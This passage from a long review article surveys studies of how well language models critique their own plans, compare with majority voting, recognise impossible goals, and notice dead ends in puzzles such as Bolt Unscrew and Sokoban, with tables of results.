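Stechly and colleagues tested three other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. The third task was the blocks world with disguised words. The table shows how many of 100 tasks GPT-4 solved in each setting.

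| Task | One answer | Self-critique | External checker that names the first error | Same prompt up to 15 times, external checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocks | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised blocks | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

In graph colouring and the disguised blocks world, the main problem was false rejection, not false acceptance. GPT-4 rejected 96% of correct colourings and 97% of correct disguised plans, so it discarded good answers and went on to worse ones. In graph colouring, it accepted 4% of the correct answers and 7% of the wrong ones, so its approval was slight evidence that a colouring was wrong. Its verdicts on disguised plans were right 80% of the time, but only because four fifths of those plans were flawed and it rejected almost everything. At those rates, the loop would need more than 160 attempts on average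 to accept a plan, and it was limited to 15.

The written criticisms were also unreliable. GPT-4 invented connections between points in the colouring tasks and misreported whether preconditions held in the planning tasks. In the Game of 24, it correctly calculated that some expressions equalled 24 but still marked them wrong, so a grader who looked only at the calculation would have counted these as successful checks.

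Stechly and colleagues' blocks results give little support to their conclusion that the detail of the feedback hardly matters as long as the checker is sound. GPT-4 solved 60 tasks when told only that its plan was wrong, and 87 when also told the first illegal step or unmet goal. That gap is far too large to be chance. In Valmeekam and colleagues' smaller test of 50 tasks, GPT-4 solved 74% with the simpler feedback and 86% with the more detailed feedback. GPT-4 could therefore use an accurate diagnosis of a plan, so its failure to produce one matters more.

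### Checking every action

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results. This Google DeepMind study came out in December 2025 but used models from October 2024, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model wrote a plan after seeing 16 solved examples. A separate prompt then gave it the rules, the task and the plan, and it judged whether the plan worked. If it rejected the plan, the program added the plan and the criticism to the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds. The researchers used VAL only to score the final plan.

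The critique prompt in effect has the model carry out VAL's procedure in writing. For each action, the model must look up the preconditions, check whether they hold, and write out the resulting state. It must not skip steps, and it must conclude that the plan is correct, that the plan is wrong, or that the goal has not been reached.

The next table gives the results with one critique per plan. The last column shows the model's improvement from its own critiques as a share of its improvement with a perfect critic.

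| Task | One plan | Self-critique | Validator as critic | Share of the validator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% | 86% |
| Blocks, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% | 63% |
| Disguised blocks | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% | 86% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Harder Logistics | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% | 70% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% | 79% |
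| Harder Mini-Grid | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% | 30% |

In Logistics, trucks and planes deliver packages between cities, and the harder version has up to eight packages. In Mini-Grid, a robot finds its way through rooms with keys. Self-critique captured less of the possible gain on the harder version of all three kinds of task that had an easier and a harder version. On the harder Logistics tasks, though, even a perfect critic would have left accuracy below 40%, so most of the remaining failures there came from planning.

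For the smaller blocks tasks, Bohnet and colleagues also ran five separate critiques of each plan and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy from 85.5% to 89.3%. Most of the critic's remaining errors were flawed plans that it accepted, and it rarely rejected a sound plan.

The criticisms also seem to have improved later plans. On 21 satellite-scheduling tasks, accuracy rose from 4.7% to 91.4%. If each of the 11 possible plans had kept the first plan's 4.7% chance of success, accuracy would have reached only about 41%, even with a perfect critic. The earlier plans and worked-out states in the prompt probably helped the model write better plans.

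One published trace shows how narrow a repair can be. The model's third plan reached the goal after six steps, but step seven then tried to pick up a block from the table when that block was on top of another. The critic correctly called this step illegal. The model could have just deleted the last two steps, but it changed step seven instead, so the new plan lifted the block off the other one and put it straight back. The critic approved this plan, which does work, although the critic's record of the state listed one block as both clear and not clear.

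### Which parts of the prompt matter

Bohnet and colleagues tested versions of the prompt with different parts removed on 1,000 tasks with three to seven blocks. The first plans were right 55% to 57% of the time in every version.

| Critique | Accuracy after ten rounds | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Five critiques with examples, majority vote | 84.6% | 14.0 |
| Two critiques with examples, both must accept | 84.5% | 12.2 |
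| One critique with examples | 79.7% | 6.3 |
| One critique without examples | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Also without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-part instruction | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last prompt still told the model to evaluate the plan carefully and reason step by step, but it gained only about one point, while the detailed prompt, which told the model to track the state after every action, gained more than 20. The model also made the fewest calls with the last prompt, which suggests that it accepted flawed plans early. This comparison is some of the most direct evidence on whether extra reasoning reveals flaws in a plan, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of structure, because the detailed prompt presumably also led to longer critiques.

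Requiring two critiques to agree did as well as a vote of five, which the acceptance formula can partly explain. Two independent critiques would both accept a flawed plan with probability f² and a sound one with probability s². With s = 0.9, f = 0.2 and p = 0.5, accuracy would rise from 82% to 95%. The measured gain was only five points, presumably because both critiques often missed the same flaw. Requiring agreement also makes the critic reject sound plans more often. The call counts imply about four plans per task with two critiques and fewer than two and a half with the vote of five.

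### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they compare self-critique with different baselines. Self-critique also raised GPT-4's blocks score in the early studies, from 40 to 55, but Stechly and colleagues found it poor compared with an external validator. Bohnet and colleagues emphasised the improvement over a single plan.

How much self-critique helps also depends heavily on the prompt. Bohnet and colleagues tried Stechly and colleagues' critique templates on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a single solved example. When the tasks were in plain English, self-critique raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 19.2% if the template did not ask the model to write out its checks, and from 20.3% to 29.7% if it did. The gains were larger when the tasks were in PDDL, from 40.3% to 47.3% without written checks and from 39.2% to 65.0% with them.

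The results also depend on the model. With DeepMind's prompt, GPT-4o rose from 42.8% to 64.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68.0% to 89.5%. Gemma-2 27B, a smaller open model, improved modestly on Logistics and not at all on blocks. Nobody in these studies ran the original GPT-4 with DeepMind's prompt, so we can't tell how much of its poor results were due to the prompt. All of these models predate the current reasoning models, which may already check each action in their traces without being told to.

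### The same tokens spent on more attempts

A critique loop uses several times as many tokens as a single answer. Comparing it with another method that uses the same number of tokens tests whether criticism is a good use of them. In mathematics, the usual alternative is to answer the question several times and take the most common answer.

The two best-known critique methods date from 2023. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its answer and rewrites it over several rounds, whether or not the answer was right. In Reflexion, the model first judges whether its answer is right. If it decides the answer is wrong, it writes down what went wrong and tries again with those notes in the prompt, so the method depends on the model noticing that it has failed.

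In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested these and other methods on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. He counted every token a method generated, including the critiques. He also drew 16 independent answers to each question and used them to calculate how accurate a majority vote would be for any number of tokens up to the total for all 16. He could then compare each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

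No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Eighteen of these involved a model inspecting its own output, and the model did worse than the vote in all 18. Ten of those differences were statistically significant within their own group of tests, but only two remained significant after correcting for all 36 comparisons. The consistent direction of the 18 results is therefore better evidence than any one of them.

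On MATH-500, Self-Refine with the 7B model scored 66.7% using 2,627 tokens per question. A single answer scored the same using 543 tokens, while a vote using as many tokens as Self-Refine scored 73.0%. Self-Refine and the single answer had identical scores in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark. Both started from the model's most likely answer, so the three rounds of criticism probably changed few answers, or spoiled as many as they fixed. Self-Refine mostly lost to voting because its extra tokens didn't improve the answers, and seldom because it made them worse.

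In another test, each model read eight of its own solutions and picked the best. Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the same eight. The most common answer was more accurate by 5 to 17 percentage points for the two smaller models, but by only 1 to 2 for the 7B model, a difference that chance could explain. The gap narrowed mainly because the 7B model disagreed with the most common answer less often. When it did disagree and exactly one of the two was right, the most common answer was still right more often.

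Reflexion never retried on the smallest model, which judged its first answer correct on all 300 questions. In the formula, this is a critic with s = f = 1. The method still looked good in the results because it used hardly more compute than a single answer. On the 3B model, Reflexion stopped after the first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions and 31% of the MATH-500 questions. Researchers who test a loop should therefore report how often the critic triggers a retry.

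These are small, old models, and Mirzaei says the results may not hold above 7B. Each call also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which cut off some of the longer solutions. When he counted only the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method had answered on the 7B model, letting the model pick scored 2.7 points higher than voting.

Voting works when right answers agree, as they do in mathematics, but a planning task can have many correct plans, and none of them may get a majority. In Stechly and colleagues' blocks tests, a vote over 15 plans solved 42 tasks, hardly more than the 40 solved with one plan, while self-critique solved 55 with an average of three or four plans. These tests did not measure token use. On the study's other three kinds of task, voting did better than self-critique, and in Kumar and Cohen's grid-navigation test, described earlier, the two were about equal. Self-critique may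 therefore be more useful in planning than in mathematics, but only if the critic is good.

### Reviewing in a fresh session

Models often overlook errors in their own text that they would correct in a user's. Tsui measured this blind spot with planted errors. A new session might avoid it, because the model then sees the work in the prompt as a text to review. *Cross-Context Review* tests this with 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The model reviewed them in the session that had produced them, or in a new session with only the finished text.

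The fresh review had an F1 score of 28.6% and the same-session review 27.1%, a difference well within chance. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that are real. Both kinds of review found about 1.4 of the five errors on average. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, lower than the fresh review by a statistically significant margin. So a fresh session seems better for a second review than the original session.

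The study's first version made broader claims. The author weakened them after finding that only the first of three runs had ranked the fresh review highest, and that the records of one same-session run could not be trusted. The reviews were also in different languages, with Korean used in the original session and English in the new one.

Stechly and colleagues and Bohnet and colleagues both sent the plan to the critic in a separate prompt, so a fresh session cannot explain the disagreement about planning. A separate prompt does make it possible to remove the planner's explanations, which could matter because some critics respond to the form of an answer. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which meaningless symbols and stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, compared with 6% for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model.

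### When the model knows it has failed

A model may repeat a mistake even after recognising that its answer is wrong. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested eight leading models of the time, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7. The models had to supply four questions for a psychological test that uses trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer, without reusing any from the published tests. The best-known trick question gives the total price of a bat and a ball and the difference between their prices, and asks what the ball costs.

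Three other language models graded the questions. If a question failed, the model was told so, wrote an explanation and advice for itself, and tried again. The experiment therefore tested whether the model could fix a failed question, not whether it could detect one. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, but 85% of the failed retries had the same kind of fault as before. Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that 75% would do so by chance, because some faults are more common than others.

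A plain request to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. Having the model explain the failure worked somewhat better overall, though the advantage was not significant for six of the eight models. So much of the improvement probably came from having another try. o4-mini once wrote that it must not use questions from the test, but wrongly classed a famous riddle about lily pads as not from the test and submitted it. It did the same on the retry.

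The five reasoning models and the three others both improved by about 22 percentage points on average, according to the pass rates listed for each model. The paper suggests that reasoning models gained less, but the group averages behind that claim, 4 points for reasoning models and 11 for the others, don't match the listed pass rates. It is safer to conclude that the two groups improved about equally, though small differences would be hard to detect with only eight sessions per model and graders that agreed only moderately with human judges.

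### Choosing a critique prompt

If a validator exists, it should decide whether a plan is valid, and the model should receive the validator's report of the first error. Otherwise, the best choice depends on how precisely someone can state the rules and how much harm accepting a flawed plan would do.

| Situation | What to ask for | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A plan with written rules | The preconditions and resulting state of every action, then a verdict | One slip in the state makes an illegal step look legal |
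| The same, where a flawed plan would do real damage | Several separate checks that must agree | All of them miss the same flaw, or they reject too many sound plans |
| A question with one short answer | Several independent answers and a vote, with no critique | A common mistake wins the vote |
| A document or program that already had one review | A second review in a new session, with only the finished text | The reviewer still misses most errors and may not know the requirements |
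| A fault that somebody else has found | An explanation of the fault and a new attempt | The new attempt has the same fault |

A bare request to review the plan carefully doesn't appear in the table because it gained so little in the DeepMind tests.

The action-by-action check is suited to finding illegal steps and unmet goals. In the five-step blocks plan, it would find the illegal step five but not the mistake at step three, so a model that repairs only the failing step may need several more rounds. Asking the model which earlier choice made the step impossible might help, but the studies above didn't test this.

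An agent that carries out its plan can replace some of this bookkeeping with observation. In *As Expected?* (2026), the model writes down the expected effect of each action, and a second prompt has it compare this with the actual outcome. Qwen3.6-Flash, a recent model, judged 202 of 232 easy cases correctly (87%) but only 44 of 68 hard ones (65%), which involved changes in objects' states or the relations between them. The check also comes after the action, which is too late if the action cannot be undone.

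Before relying on any of these prompts, a researcher can estimate s and f with the test on saved plans described earlier. If s ÷ f is close to one, a retry loop will use more tokens without making the accepted plans more reliable. If the ratio is high but the critic accepts hardly anything, as GPT-4 did with the disguised blocks, the loop will usually run out of attempts. The saved plans should come from the same model and kind of task as the loop, because GPT-4's rate of rejecting sound plans went from 15% to 97% when only the words changed.

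## Dead ends and impossible goals in puzzles

Checking a plan one action at a time can turn up no errors even when the puzzle cannot be solved. Some tasks had an impossible goal from the start, and in others the model made the goal impossible with a legal move that looked sensible.

### Goals that no plan can reach

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, gave impossible blocks tasks to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 100 solvable tasks with three to five blocks and made each goal contradictory by adding a requirement. For example, A might have to be on both B and C. They wrote the tasks in PDDL because in plain English a model could argue that A is "on" B when C sits between them.

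o1-preview stated that the task was impossible in 27 of the 100 cases. In another 19 it returned an empty plan without explanation, and in the remaining 54 it wrote out a full plan, which could not work. Valmeekam and colleagues counted the empty plans as wrong, since an empty plan is correct only if the starting state already satisfies the goal. The model never called any of 600 solvable tasks impossible. Earlier models had generally never called any task impossible, whether it was or not.

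A model can spot this kind of impossibility from the goal alone, without any search, because a block cannot rest directly on two others. o1-preview solved nearly all the ordinary versions of these tasks, so it probably missed most of the contradictions because it started planning without checking whether the goal made sense.

When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, o1-preview did worse on both impossible and solvable tasks. It identified only 16 of the 100 impossible tasks, returned empty plans for 5 and wrote full plans for the other 79. It also wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable tasks impossible.

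o1-preview correctly identified 16 of the 100 impossible tasks (16%), but it also called 69 of the 600 solvable tasks impossible (11.5%), so only 19% of its claims of impossibility were right. At the same rates, 58% would have been right if half of the tasks had been impossible. Whatever the mix of tasks, a claim of impossibility raised the odds that a task was impossible by a factor of only about 1.4, the ratio of the two rates.

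With only 100 impossible tasks, the difference between 16% and 11.5% could also be due to chance. So there is little evidence that o1-preview could tell an impossible task from a hard one when the tasks were renamed. It may have said "impossible" just because it had failed to find a plan, as o4-mini perhaps did with the solvable river crossings. On the ordinary blocks tasks, o1-preview rarely said a task was impossible, but it was reliable when it did.

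o1-preview dates from 2024, so these percentages say nothing about current models. The closest evidence on models from 2026 comes from puzzles that started out solvable and became unsolvable during play.

### A chess position with no mate in one

A person can also give a model a false premise directly. In a private test, the journalist Kelsey Piper posted a complicated middlegame chess position with the words "mate in one". There was no mate in one, and a model passed if it said so. According to *Question the Premise* (2025), a blog post about the test, the first model to pass was OpenAI's o4-mini-high in April 2025, after about seven minutes of reasoning.

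The premise that a chess position allows checkmate in one move is easy to check in principle. There are usually only a few dozen legal moves, and a player can try each one. If none gives checkmate, the premise is false. A model that accepts the premise will instead look for the most promising checking move, and may then give a false reason why the king cannot escape.

The post credits the long reasoning for the success. That is plausible, because going through every move takes a lot of text, but o4-mini-high was also a new model, and the post doesn't report a result for the same model at a lower effort setting. It also doesn't report a false-alarm rate.

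A better version would mix positions that have a mate in one with similar positions that don't, and run the same model on all of them at several reasoning budgets. A chess program can label the positions instantly, so the experiment would be easy to run.

### Can this partial solution still be completed?

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FINEREASON*, turned the question into a task they call state checking. They used four kinds of puzzle: Sudoku, graph colouring, the Game of 24, and grid puzzles in which the player uses clues to match people with attributes such as appointment times. For each puzzle, a program explored the possible positions one step at a time, for example by adding a single digit to a Sudoku. It labelled a position solvable if at least one full solution could be reached from it.

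The model received the rules, the current position and the positions visited earlier, and had to classify the current position as solvable or unsolvable. Each type of puzzle had 500 positions, half of them unsolvable. Some unsolvable positions already broke a rule, such as a Sudoku with two 1s in a row. Others broke no rule yet but could not be completed. The published scores combine both kinds of unsolvable position, so a high score doesn't prove that a model can look ahead.

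For each model, Chen, Xu and colleagues give the share of unsolvable positions it recognised and the share of its "unsolvable" verdicts that were right. The false-alarm rate follows from these two numbers. The table shows the results for Sudoku.

| Model | Unsolvable positions recognised | Solvable positions called unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | 2.4% |
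| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 87.2% | about 48% |
| o1 | 73.2% | about 11% |

The two models without reasoning training classified almost every position as solvable. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking recognised 87.2% of dead ends, compared with 3.2% for the non-reasoning Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it also rejected nearly half of the good positions. The gap between its two rejection rates was about 39 points, compared with less than one point for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it did distinguish dead ends from good positions better. Much of its higher dead-end score, though, came from a greater tendency to reject positions of either kind. o1 recognised fewer dead ends than Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking but was much better at telling the two kinds of position apart.

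Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores, which combine the two published numbers, that reasoning models generally detect unsolvable positions well. o1's score of 79.4% on Sudoku fits that conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 74.0% fits it less well, because calling every position unsolvable would have scored 66.7%.

Non-reasoning models did much better on the Game of 24, where few steps are left to consider. GPT-4o recognised 95.6% of the unsolvable positions, although it rejected about 30% of the solvable ones. o1 recognised the same share of unsolvable positions but rejected only about 1% of the solvable ones. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that Sudoku is harder to judge because a solution is many more steps away.

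In a separate test, o1 solved no Sudokus from start to finish but judged 81% of Sudoku positions correctly. A model can therefore recognise some dead ends in puzzles that it cannot solve.

A model that recognises a dead end may still choose the wrong next move. In the benchmark's other task, the researchers told the model whether the position was solvable and asked it to make one move. If the position was unsolvable, the right move was to undo the last step. o1 moved correctly in 70.2% of Sudoku positions and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 48.8%. Most of the models did much worse on the unsolvable positions, even though they had been told which ones these were.

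The researchers also read through o1's mistakes in state checking. The most common kind, at 39%, was misusing information the puzzle supplied. In one grid puzzle, o1 assigned Joey the $125 cake despite a clue that his cake was a different one. After such an error, a model can reason carefully for a long time about the wrong puzzle state.

### Running out of holes

A program chose the positions in those tests. Models may find it harder to recognise a dead end they reached through their own moves, because they had a reason for each move. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with six browser-based puzzle games. The model sees screenshots and acts by clicking and dragging. It gets no explanation of the rules and has one hour for each objective, which is usually a series of levels at one difficulty. In two of the games, a legal move can make a level unsolvable, and the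 game gives no warning.

One of these is Bolt Unscrew, in which screws hold a set of boards in place and the player has to remove every board. The player has to move each screw they take out to an empty hole. A board comes off when nothing holds it, which can make holes available again. A move that frees no board uses up a hole. Once there are no empty holes, no screw can move and the player has to restart.

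If a player starts unscrewing a board with three screws when only two holes are empty, the first two screws fill the holes and the third has nowhere to go. Both moves are legal and bring the board closer to coming off, but together they lose the level. A player who watches only the boards will use up the empty holes too quickly.

The researchers' program certifies a dead end only when no screw can move. Its certificates are always right, but they can come late, because a board may become unsolvable several moves before the last hole fills up.

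The diagnostic experiments use three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family: Sol, Terra and Luna. On the first hard level, a known solution and the model both start by removing four boards in three moves, with two holes left. The solution's next move frees three more boards and reopens a hole. The model instead filled its remaining holes and lost with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It followed this path in 10 of 12 attempts.

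Across all the repeated attempts, the models made 73 moves with one empty hole left, and 55 of them filled the hole and ended the level. In 28 of those 55, the model predicted in its stated reason that the move would free a board. This count is approximate because it comes from a search for words such as "release" and "free". It still shows that many of the fatal moves came from a wrong prediction about the effect of a single move, which the model could have corrected by checking what else held the board.

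Some of those 73 positions may have been unsolvable before the model moved. The clearest cases are 17 attempts at levels that start with only one empty hole, which were certainly solvable. The model's first move lost 15 of these attempts.

### Mistaking a lost board for a missed click

To test whether a model notices that it is stuck, Zhang, Lu and colleagues saved 24 boards with certified dead ends and let Sol continue from each one for five minutes. They did this three times. The first time, they gave Sol no extra information. The second time, they told it that the board could not be completed by normal play and needed recovery. The third time, they also named the restart button. The table gives counts out of 24 runs.

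| Added message | Restarted promptly | Recovered within five minutes | Blamed a missed click |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| The board needs recovery | 22 | 23 | 3 |
| The same, with the name of the restart button | 22 | 22 | 5 |

On a lost board, the game rejects every move, and a rejected move looks the same as a click that missed its target. In two thirds of the runs without a message, Sol concluded that its click had missed and tried clicking elsewhere. This is a reasonable guess, because in most software a click that does nothing usually did miss. A planning test in text would not have this ambiguity, so Sol might recognise more dead ends there.

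In these tests, Sol recognised a third of its dead ends. In seven of its eight unaided recoveries, it correctly explained before restarting that the holes were full. When run without any message on 12 boards that could still be solved, it restarted none of them, but 12 boards are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%.

Because the message identified the dead ends, the rise from 8 to 23 recoveries shows that Sol could respond to them, not that it got better at recognising them. Naming the restart button made no further difference, which also suggests that Sol did not need to be told how to recover.

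The other two models, Terra and Luna, were tested on a smaller set of six boards. Without help, Terra recovered on five and Luna on none. With the message, Terra recovered on all six and Luna on five. In the other game with dead ends, Nut and Bolt, a player sorts coloured nuts by moving them between bolts. None of the three models recovered in any of 27 trials, including 18 in which the researchers told them that recovery was necessary. A lost Nut and Bolt board often still allows legal moves, and a human player typically made five of them before undoing or restarting. The models may have given more weight to the available moves than to the message.

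### Restarting and losing the same way

A restart makes the board solvable again, but the model still has to play differently to solve it. Sol recovered after a message in 45 runs but never finished the level in the remaining time. In 34 of those runs, it reached a new certified dead end, typically about two minutes later, and in 29 of those 34 it made some visible progress first.

Memory of the failed attempt did not help. For each of 24 failed attempts, Sol restarted the level and tried again under three conditions: with no record of the attempt, with the full record, or with a summary the model had written. Of these 72 retries, 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. Including a follow-up with all three models, none of the 126 retries completed the level.

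Each retry had a five-minute limit, which may have cut off a few good attempts. The limit cannot explain the overall result, because most retries reached a dead end before the time ran out.

The summaries were of little use because in all 24 the model blamed the failure on clicks that had not registered or on missing information. It never mentioned that the holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and in 15 summaries it advised that the next attempt continue where the failed one had left off. The record it was given often stopped just before the final position, so it did not always see the dead end it had to explain. However, earlier screenshots in several of the records did show that the holes were full.

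The models may also have failed because they didn't know a rule, since they had to work out the rules by playing. To test this, the researchers gave Sol a card with each game's rules. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In 7 of the 16 sessions in which Sol could state every rule at the end, it still left levels unsolved. A model can know that a screw needs an empty hole without noticing that its next move will fill the last one.

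GPT-6 Astra did much better overall, with an average success rate of 91.7% when it could only click and drag. It completed 15 of the 16 objectives and failed only on the hard levels of Bolt Unscrew, where it cleared three of eight, or four when it could also write programs. The researchers tested only the GPT-5.6 models on recognising dead ends, so it is unknown how often Astra recognises one without help.

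One human player completed all 16 objectives, including Bolt Unscrew, but reached a dead end in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels. The AI models reached one in 173 of 439 attempts, though many of the models never got past the easy levels. The hard levels took the human player 2,500 clicks and 52 restarts.

The human seems to have learned more from each failure than Astra did. On the fourth hard level, the human ran out of holes on the first attempt before removing any boards, then changed the opening and removed 12 of the 14 boards on the second attempt, and cleared the level on the third. Astra, with programming allowed, ran out of holes without removing a board on each of its first five attempts, and cleared the level on the eighth. On the hardest Nut and Bolt level, by contrast, Astra needed 65 changes to the board and no resets, while the human needed 431 changes and 17 resets.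 Only one human played, so it is unclear how typical either result is.

Models can also get stuck in puzzles that have no dead ends. In Maze Paint, where the player slides a ball to paint every square, a level always stays solvable, but the last few squares often require moves that paint nothing new. At this stage, 30% of moves in unsuccessful attempts returned to an earlier position, compared with 6% in successful ones. The unsuccessful attempts may have been at harder levels, but a model that kept a list of earlier positions could still have noticed that it was repeating them.

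### Which pushes lose a Sokoban level

Sokoban dead ends are harder to notice than those in Bolt Unscrew because the player can usually keep moving. Zhang, Tan and colleagues sorted them by cause in *Lost in the Grid*. The simplest case is a box in a corner. A box against a wall can only slide along it, because the player cannot get behind the box to push it away. If it cannot reach a marked square that way, the level is lost. Boxes can also block each other, and in some positions only a full search shows that the level cannot be solved.

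OpenAI's GPT-6.1 wrote a complete plan for each of 225 levels. It solved 61.8% of the levels when given the board as an image and 66.2% when given it as text. The table lists the causes of the dead ends in its plans.

| Cause | Board as picture | Board as text |
|---|---|---|
| Box in a corner | 13 | 7 |
| Box against a wall | 11 | 10 |
| Boxes blocking each other | 3 | 1 |
| Shown only by full search | 10 | 4 |
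| Total | 37 | 22 |

Corners and walls account for 24 of the 37 dead ends with pictures and 17 of the 22 with text. GPT-6.1 could have caught these by checking the squares around the box, without searching through future moves. On small and medium boards, it predicted the result of a single move correctly at least 98% of the time, so it could generally predict where a push would put the box but apparently didn't check whether the box could ever leave the corner or wall again.

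In another version, the model made up to three moves at a time and then saw the updated board. GPT-6.1's success rate rose to 81.3% with pictures and 85.3% with text, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 87.1% and 84.0%. Of the two models' 140 failed attempts, 131 ended in a dead end. Losing track of the board cannot explain many of these failures, because the models saw it again after every few moves.

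The high share of dead ends is partly a result of the design. An attempt ended as soon as the solver found that the level was lost, but otherwise a model could make up to three times as many moves as the solver's solution required. Ending attempts this way meant that the models never had a chance to recognise that they were stuck and start again. The study therefore measures how well models avoid dead ends, and Bolt Unscrew gives better evidence on whether models notice them.

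Training a model to read the board better did not reduce the number of dead ends. Zhang, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, to identify what was in each square. Its success rate on boards shown as pictures rose from 5.8% to 20.4%, mostly because it stopped moving without touching a box, but about 155 of its 225 attempts still ended in a dead end. Training it on the solver's solutions lowered its success rate on boards shown as text from 32.4% to 18.7% and raised its dead ends from 135 to 159. The solutions contain only good pushes, which may be why they did not teach the model to recognise bad ones.

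### Can this run still finish?

An agent working for a user also needs to know when to give up, whatever is stopping it from finishing. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave five models tasks that included Sokoban levels, searches for information and software repairs. They recorded each run and replayed it to the same model one turn at a time. At each turn, the model had to estimate how much more of its budget it would need or declare that it could not finish. The budget for Sokoban was 2,500 tokens.

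"Impossible" here means only that the run will not succeed within its budget, which is a weaker meaning than in the other tests. A solvable level therefore counts as impossible if the model is too slow. Running a solver on the recorded Sokoban positions would distinguish runs that reached an unsolvable position from runs that were only too slow.

The models' predictions were too optimistic. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They began predicting success much less often only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

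The next table gives the Sokoban results. The third column is the F1 score for predicting failure. The last column is a rough estimate of what a model would score by declaring every run impossible. The estimate is based on how often the model failed and assumes that all runs were equally long.

| Model | Levels solved | F1 for predicting failure | Always "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.2% | 16.0% | 61% |
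| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 33.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.1% | 79.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 35.2% | 32.8% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 20.4% | 96% |

Opus solved the most levels but was the worst at predicting its own failures. Qwen solved almost none, yet usually predicted success. Gemini's predictions scored by far the best, but only slightly better than always predicting failure would have. Gemini also had the best combined score for predicting success and failure, at 61.9%, so it was not simply predicting failure every time.

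Even these late warnings were useful. Across all the tasks, stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens each model spent on failed runs. It would also have stopped some runs that went on to succeed, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the tokens cost and how much a failure matters.

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of this task. Its accuracy at predicting whether a Sokoban run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%, and they conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only to learn how to express it. The model may instead have learned how often runs fail, since longer training did make it predict success less often. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often it predicted failure for runs that succeeded.

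### How much the models reasoned

Most of these studies did not vary how long a model reasoned, so they cannot show directly whether reasoning longer would help it recognise more dead ends.

| Study | Variation in reasoning |
|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues, impossible blocks tasks | None: one model at one setting |
| Piper's chess test | None within a model: one time reported for one success |
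| Chen, Xu and colleagues, state checking | Only between reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Zhang, Lu and colleagues, Bolt Unscrew | None: a fixed effort setting for each model |
| Zhang, Tan and colleagues, Sokoban | On or off for one small model, which predicted single moves |
| Lin and colleagues, unfinished runs | None in the main experiments |

The Sokoban study compared Qwen3-8B with and without reasoning, using boards written as text. The model predicted the result of a single move correctly 85.7% of the time with reasoning and 22.3% without, when guessing would give 20%. A model that can't tell whether a box will move can't recognise that the box will get stuck, so Qwen3-8B would need reasoning to recognise dead ends. The study didn't test this model on dead ends, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning is enough.

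The token counts in LongPuzzleBench suggest another reason for caution. In the main evaluation, Sol averaged about 180 tokens per request, including its reasoning, and Astra about 150. Each request usually led to one or two clicks. That many tokens is enough to justify a move briefly but hardly enough to work through several alternatives, so the models that failed on Bolt Unscrew were reasoning very little at each step.

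Longer reasoning might therefore help a great deal, but the other models' results don't show this. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash wrote about 1,500 tokens per request and cleared none of the hard Bolt Unscrew levels by clicking alone, while Sol cleared two. The comparison is weak evidence because these are different models and the one-hour limit disadvantages any model that takes longer to think.

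Researchers could test the effect of longer reasoning directly by running Sol on the 24 lost boards and the 12 solvable ones at low, medium and high effort, without any message, and counting how often it restarts each kind. They would need to limit moves instead of time, since a model that reasons for longer could otherwise use up its five minutes before restarting.

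## Plans that an opponent can defeat

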